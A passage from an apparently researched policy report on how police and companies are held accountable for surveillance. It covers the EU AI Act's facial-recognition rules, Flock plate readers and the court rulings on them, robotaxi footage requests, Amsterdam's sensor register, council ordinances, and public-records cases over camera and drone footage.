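- locating or identifying a suspect in a listed serious crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Police can use these exceptions only in countries whose own law provides for them. They must first assess the effect on people's rights, register the system, and get permission from a judge or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency they can start at once and apply within 24 hours, but if the judge or authority refuses, they must stop and delete everything they collected.

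It is important that police apply for permission before tracking someone, because people tracked wrongly may never find out and so never be able to complain. The application also records whom the police were looking for, where and why.

The rules for recorded footage are looser than those for live identification. If police film a demonstration at noon and run the faces through a database that evening, the Act treats the system as high-risk instead of banning it. Under Article 26, police must also get permission for targeted searches of this kind, within 48 hours at the latest, except when they are first identifying a suspect from evidence of the crime. But this requirement is one of the high-risk rules, which now take effect on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The amendments left the ban on live identification in place.

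In 2025 Hungary's parliament allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned assemblies, including Budapest Pride. Attending one is a minor offence, far below the four-year threshold, so identifying marchers live would break the ban on live facial recognition. It is unclear whether identifying them from photographs the next day would also break it.

There is little evidence yet on whether the ban has changed police practice. Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but each country decides how far it can fine its own public bodies, so police forces may never face the largest fines.

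A more basic difficulty is that using the exceptions requires equipment that could follow anyone. A city that wants to find missing children with live facial recognition has to install the cameras and software, then rely on officers to ask permission before using them.

### Flock's plate-reader network

The United States has no comparable federal law for licence-plate readers. Flock Safety operates more than 120,000 of them, according to the civil liberties lawyer Chad Marlow (Marlow, *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat*, 2026). Police elsewhere may be able to search the database of sightings, and the software alerts officers when a plate is on a list of wanted vehicles.

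In Tulsa County, Oklahoma, deputy sheriff Freddie Alaniz looked up a car whose only suspicious feature was its California plates. He typed "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons, although he had seen no violation, according to Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026). He received a month of the car's movements, with more than 50 sightings in several states, according to Sanders's *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (2026). The typed reasons resemble the declared purposes in Fujii's scheme, but no auditor checks them.

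Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process* reports that a Kansas police chief used license plate readers to stalk his ex-girlfriend, and that immigration officers obtained informal access to camera networks despite state laws against it. By the end of July 2026, Georgia had arrested at least 20 officials for misusing the database, according to headlines collected by the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm.

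Some cases are harder to judge. In May 2025, Texas authorities searched 83,000 cameras nationwide for a woman who they said had self-administered an abortion. The search included cameras in Washington and Illinois, where abortion is legal. The sheriff said that her family feared she would bleed to death and that his office wanted to get her to a hospital. If so, most people would want police to make the search. Someone reading the log cannot tell from a one-line reason whether his account is right.

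Alerts can also be wrong. The Flaw's *Surveillance Technologies* reports that one driver, Upchurch, received a $35,000 settlement from the officer who arrested him after a mistaken alert. Two headlines listed by the Institute for Justice give an error rate of 71% in one California city. One describes it as the share of plates the cameras got wrong, while the other links it to many bad alerts. The second interpretation is much more plausible, because even an accurate camera system can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose 100,000 cars pass, ten are wanted, and the software finds all ten. If it also mistakes 25 other plates for wanted ones, 25 of its 35 alerts (71%) are wrong. An officer should therefore compare the photograph with the list before stopping anyone.

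Police and Flock argue that license plate readers solve crimes. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, notes that defenders cite studies suggesting the readers can reduce car thefts, and individual cases in which the readers helped. These benefits justify letting police search for particular cars more than they justify keeping records of everyone else's movements for a month.

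### Keeping less and sharing less

In August 2026 Flock announced that it would recommend keeping plate data for seven days instead of 30 and would add controls against abuse (McGreevy, *Flock Safety instituting new privacy measures in response to backlash*, 2026). With a seven-day limit, the Oklahoma deputy would have seen about 12 sightings instead of 50 (50 × 7 ÷ 30). But the company only recommends this period to police agencies (Times Republican, *Flock Safety tightens safeguards as states, cities question surveillance network*, 2026). Marlow thinks one of the changes may be an improvement but most of the others treat privacy as a public relations problem.

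A statute can require surveillance data to be deleted. At least 28 states have laws on plate readers, according to State of Surveillance's *License Plate Reader Laws by State (2026)*. New Hampshire's law, among the strictest, requires records of plates that match no list to be deleted within three minutes. The law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson explains the appeal of such limits in Bolts' *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once Surveillance* (2026): police cannot obtain data that a company has destroyed, or has encrypted so that even the company cannot read it.

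Deleting images quickly means investigators lose evidence of crimes that people report late. It can also destroy evidence of police misconduct, unless the law treats images differently from the logs of who searched them. We would delete most images within days but keep the logs for years, because a stalking victim may not suspect anything until long after the search.

Limits on sharing are meant to keep outsiders from freely using a local camera's data. In Connecticut, for example, Flock cannot share license plate data for immigration enforcement, according to *Flock Cameras And Their Contracts Can (And Do) Have State-Specific Provisions* (Braga, 2026). Such a limit works only if the police know who can search their data, and some do not. In March 2026, a resident asked the police at the College of William & Mary in Virginia how the college's Flock data was shared, and the chief, Don Butler,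 asked the company. Several days later, a Flock vice president sent scripted answers that Butler could forward to residents but that did not directly address his question, according to *Inside Virginia's city halls, concerns, confusion rise with Flock surveillance protests* (Falayi, 2026). The college called the exchange standard.

### Do police need a warrant?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, and a warrant requires probable cause. If looking up a car's history is a search, an officer generally has to persuade a judge first. In late 2026 the courts disagreed about this:

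| When | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Federal court, Virginia | Norfolk's citywide Flock network does not amount to a search |
| June 2026 | US Supreme Court | Obtaining a suspect's location data from Google is a search |
| October 2026 | Federal court, Oklahoma | The deputy's search was unconstitutional, and the evidence is excluded |
| October 2026 | California judge | San Jose's network survives a challenge under the state constitution |
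| Reported November 2026 | Ohio court | Police do not need a warrant |
| November 2026 | Federal court, Alabama | The search was lawful, and the evidence stays |

The Norfolk case, which Parsi criticises in *ALPRs and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), was on appeal in July. WV MetroNews' *Does Chatrie Put Flock Cameras on Constitutional Thin Ice?* (2026) points out that the appeals court can now take account of the Supreme Court's decision in the Google case, *Chatrie v. United States*. Frank's *Courts Are Undecided As To Whether Police Need Warrants* (2026) covers the Ohio ruling. Tokson considers the recent decisions a sign that plate readers are unconstitutional, while Reason describes legal challenges as almost uniformly unsuccessful. The count of rulings so far supports Reason, but *Chatrie* gives judges grounds to reconsider the older ones.

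The judges differ mainly over whether to assess each sighting of a car or its whole recorded history. Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama held that a driver on a public road has no reasonable expectation of privacy, and that a license plate reader gives only a snapshot of a car. Judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma considered what the snapshots reveal together.

Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* makes a good argument for the first view. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for phone records containing about 101 locations a day over 127 days. The Oklahoma car had roughly 1.7 sightings a day, about one-sixtieth as many. But the argument weakens with every camera Flock adds, and Lewis declined to speculate about what the network might become. *Chatrie* also suggests that even fairly brief tracking may need scrutiny.

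A warrant rule would have stopped Alaniz, who had no evidence to show a judge. The Kansas chief would have had to lie under oath to get a warrant. Flock supports state laws on its cameras but opposes a warrant requirement, according to TechSpot's *Flock backs state rules for its license plate cameras* (2026). One practical objection is that police starting an investigation may have a plate number but not yet probable cause. Another is delay, though existing law lets police act without a warrant in a real emergency, which might cover the Texas search. We would require a warrant to search a car's past movements but not to receive immediate alerts about stolen cars.

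Even then, the usual remedy helps only people whom the police charge with a crime, such as the Oklahoma defendant, who could ask Hill to exclude the evidence. A woman whose ex-partner looks up her car cannot use that remedy and will probably never learn of the search, so she needs somebody to audit the logs and punish misuse.

### Police requests for robotaxi video

Waymo's cars have as many as 29 cameras each, so they record crimes unrelated to the ride. Neuman's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026) reports that police used one car's video of a hit-and-run in Los Angeles. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, says the company considers only formal requests for footage, such as search warrants and court orders (EconoTimes, *Waymo Says It Considers Footage Requests Through Formal Legal Process*, 2026). This makes it harder for police to use the fleet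 as a free network of thousands of moving cameras.

But the same policy can keep evidence of a crash from the police. Of 88 Waymo crashes reported to police in metropolitan Phoenix between September 2020 and December 2024, 43 were hit-and-runs, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026). After a 2023 hit-and-run in Chandler, a passenger gave officers a photograph of the fleeing car's plate. The officers repeatedly asked Waymo for its video, never received it, and let the case go inactive. They could presumably have applied for a warrant, but few officers are likely to do so over a minor collision.

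Missy Cummings, who studies autonomous vehicles at George Mason University, suspects that companies hold back footage because it could show their cars braking for things that are not there. She offered no evidence that this happened in Phoenix. Still, withholding footage to protect passers-by also protects the company. If a robotaxi is in a crash, we think police should get outside video from the minute or two around the crash without a warrant, but they should need one for video of passengers or for footage sought in an unrelated crime.

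A warrant requirement also offers no protection when the company volunteers information. In July 2026, Waymo disabled a car in San Mateo, California, and called the police about its two 15-year-old passengers, who were allegedly drinking and shooting toy guns from the car. Police defended the stop because the call mentioned a firearm. They released the teenagers to their parents and said charges would depend on video from inside the car.

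A human taxi driver might well have made the same call, but Alessandro Acquisti of MIT observes that robotaxi passengers may not know that the car is monitoring them or how the company will use the recording. Google's transparency report covers Waymo, its sister company under Alphabet. The report lists nearly 290,000 government requests in the first half of 2025, more than 80% of which led to some disclosure. But those totals cover all of Google's platforms, so they don't show how often police receive robotaxi video. Publishing a separate figure for Waymo would take little effort.

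### Amsterdam's register of sensors

Someone who wants to complain about a camera first has to find out who owns it. Since December 2021, Amsterdam has required companies, public bodies and research institutions to report the sensors they place in public space. The city's online map shows each sensor's type and the organisation responsible for it. This register provides the ownership information that the researchers who counted cameras in street images usually could not see.

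Private individuals do not have to report their cameras, so doorbell cameras are missing from the city's map. Because the map shows fixed points, it works better for cameras on poles than for those on drones or robotaxis. The city also depends on owners to report honestly, though volunteers who map cameras could look for unregistered ones.

There is little evidence on whether the register has changed what organisations install. Its main weakness is that a resident who learns about a camera on the way to work still has to walk past it, and the map does not record what anyone does with the images. The register is mostly useful for helping people make further enquiries, such as requesting their own data under the GDPR.

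Police forces have to register their biometric systems in the EU's planned database of high-risk AI systems, but in a section that the public cannot see. Regulators can consult that section, which may be enough to catch an unlawful system, but a resident who suspects that a station has facial recognition will have to ask a regulator.

### Council votes and annual reports

More than 20 American cities and counties, including Seattle, Oakland and San Francisco, have ordinances that give elected councils control over surveillance technology. A department that wants a drone or a license plate reader typically has to publish a use policy and an impact assessment, hold a public hearing and get the council's approval. It then reports each year on how it used the technology. San Francisco's 2019 ordinance also banned city departments from using facial recognition.

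These laws address the problem of police acquiring a whole network before any elected official has considered it, which warrant requirements do not prevent. They also give residents a forum with real power, since a council can refuse funding. More than 80 cities have cancelled or declined to renew contracts for license plate readers, according to Tokson, although many councils can do that without a special ordinance.

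Research on compliance is less encouraging. In *Municipal surveillance regulation and algorithmic accountability* (2019), Young, Katell and Krafft studied Seattle's ordinance and found notable cases in which city employees did not recognise that a technology relied on algorithms or machine learning. Employees cannot report an algorithm they have not recognised, so the council may not know to ask about it.

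New York's 2020 law is weaker because it requires the police to publish policies but not to win a vote. The city's Department of Investigation reviewed those policies in 2022 and criticised them for using general, repetitive language and for grouping different technologies together. The police can therefore comply with the law while giving residents very little information.

Police can also get around limits on a technology by asking another force to use it for them. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin, which both restrict facial recognition, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. An ordinance therefore has to cover searches that others run on the department's behalf, as well as the department's own equipment.

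After a council approves a camera that reads plates, the supplier may add software that judges behaviour. The ACLU warned that Flock was analysing driving patterns to identify suspicious vehicles, which is different from looking for a known stolen car. We would require a new vote for such a feature, even if the camera stays the same.

Council votes can be a weak control even when the police comply with them. Councils may approve whatever the police ask for, particularly after a serious crime, and the majority they represent may not be the people the cameras record most. A small town's council also has little expertise for questioning a supplier's sales staff. These are good reasons to combine votes with an outside audit, but the votes are still useful because residents can remove councillors, which they can't do with executives at a supplier such as Flock.

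### A public request for Flock's images

Public access to the pictures a surveillance system takes is the most direct legal way for people to watch back. In April 2025 Jose Rodriguez, a tattoo artist, asked cities in Washington State for all the pictures their Flock cameras had taken between 5 and 6 pm on 30 March. He later narrowed a request to a single camera. Stanwood and Sedro-Woolley sued him to block the requests.

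On 6 November 2025 Judge Elizabeth Neidzwski of Skagit County ruled that the Flock surveillance images were public records and "not exempt from disclosure", according to 404 Media's *Judge Rules Flock Surveillance Images Are Public Records*. The ruling applied even though a private company stored the images. The judge wrote, in a passage quoted by the digital-rights group EFF, that the cities had paid for the images and used them for a governmental purpose. Rodriguez still did not get the images he had requested, because they had been automatically deleted after 30 days, according to the 404 Media article.

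The two cities had already switched off their cameras. Redmond, Lynnwood and Skamania County switched theirs off after the ruling, according to GeekWire's *Washington state cities turn off license plate reader cameras amid ruling*. In December, a Pierce County judge reached the opposite conclusion about Flock records. A Snohomish County judge later agreed with Neidzwski, and the city in that case said it would appeal, according to HeraldNet's *Snohomish County judge rules Flock camera footage is public record*.

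The legislature then passed a Driver Privacy Act that exempts plate-reader data from disclosure, so the public can no longer get the images through new requests. A Skagit judge held that the Act did not cancel requests people had already made, according to Stop Flock's *Sedro-Woolley, Stanwood still required to turn over Flock camera images*.

### Did opening the footage create equiveillance?

For a few months, Washington State came close to the arrangement David Brin prefers, in which any resident of a city can look through any of its cameras. In a Snohomish County case, a city's lawyer warned that a stalker could use this access to learn a target's routine. The judge asked whether only the city should be allowed to invade everybody's privacy.

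License plate camera footage can help stalkers whether it is kept secret or made public. The case of the Kansas police chief shows that secrecy does not stop a stalker who is a police officer. Opening the footage to everyone would give every stalker in the state the same access. A sheriff quoted in InvestigateWest's *Washington scrambles to regulate license plate cameras that could aid stalkers* imagined a violent man requesting every sighting of his ex-girlfriend's car.

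The exchange is also unequal. If Flock's 120,000 readers scan 20 billion vehicles a month, as The Flaw reports, an average reader records about 5,500 a day. Releasing one day's pictures from one reader would expose thousands of drivers but wouldn't show which officers had searched for them or why. The residents would mostly gain a view of one another, which is closer to coveillance than to equiveillance.

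The tattoo artist's request pressured the cities into weighing the drawbacks of their cameras, which they had not done before, and perhaps that was its main effect. Several preferred having no cameras to having cameras that everyone could use. Officials may have wanted to protect residents, to avoid the work of answering requests, or to avoid showing how much they were collecting.

A better approach would be to publish the search log, which would reveal more about how officers use the cameras and much less about drivers. The log could show the officer's agency, the time, the stated reason and the number of cameras searched, with the license plate removed. Drivers who prove that a car is theirs could also ask for its sightings, though a car shared by a couple would need extra care.

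### Chula Vista's drone videos

The case for releasing footage is stronger for police drones, because a drone sent to an emergency films how the authorities respond. Chula Vista, California, sends drones to some 911 calls, and a remote pilot streams the video to officers. In 2021 Arturo Castañares, who publishes La Prensa San Diego, requested a month of the videos. The city refused to release any, arguing that all were investigative records, and a trial court agreed.

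In December 2023 the California Court of Appeal rejected the blanket refusal to release police drone footage and distinguished three kinds of video. Police may withhold footage that belongs to an investigation file and footage they took to find out whether somebody was breaking the law. The exemption for investigations does not cover footage from other calls, such as those about a stranded motorist or a mountain lion. According to JD Supra's *California Supreme Court Denies Petition for Review in Police Drone Footage Case*, the California Supreme Court had already held in 2017 that licence plate scans are not investigative records, because they do not target any particular crime. The Supreme Court was still concerned about drivers' privacy, and sent that case back to consider whether the data could be anonymised.

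In May 2025 a San Diego judge ordered the city to release 25 police drone videos, according to Trellis' *Court Orders Release of Police Drone Footage in Landmark California Case*. The state supreme court declined to hear the city's case that August, its second refusal, according to StateScoop. Police departments in California must therefore assess drone videos case by case, as McNabb explains in *California Supreme Court Declines to Review Drone Footage Disclosure Case* (2025).

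The result is fairer than Washington's all-or-nothing dispute, because someone reviews each video and can blur a face or a back garden. It is also slow; according to La Prensa San Diego, Castañares waited four years for 25 videos, even though his request had excluded any tied to police investigations. The rule also withholds the footage that matters most for accountability, because a drone that follows a suspect is filming an investigation. Someone whom police injure during a chase may have to sue to get the video.

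### The controls against the six steps

In this table, the event is a misuse of the watching system, and each cell states what a control contributes to one step between that misuse and a consequence.

| Control | Trace | Preservation | Outside access | Interpretation | Forum | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban and authorisation | Application for each live use | Official files | Regulators | Stated purpose | Judge, usually beforehand | Stop and delete; fines on police vary by country |
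| Warrant | Sworn application | Court file | Defendant, if charged | Stated grounds | Judge, before and after | Court may exclude evidence |
| Limits on retention and sharing | None | Images go sooner; search logs should stay | Fewer agencies can search | None | None | Depends on the law or contract |
| Sensor register | Shows the sensor, not its use | Public map | Anyone | Owner and type of sensor | Shows whom to ask | None for misuse |
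| Council vote and annual report | Yearly account of use | Published reports | Anyone | Often too general | Council | Refusal or cancellation |
| Public access to footage | What the camera saw, not who searched | Only until deletion | Anyone who asks | Better for drones than plate readers | Press and public; courts rule on access | Publicity; some cities switched off |
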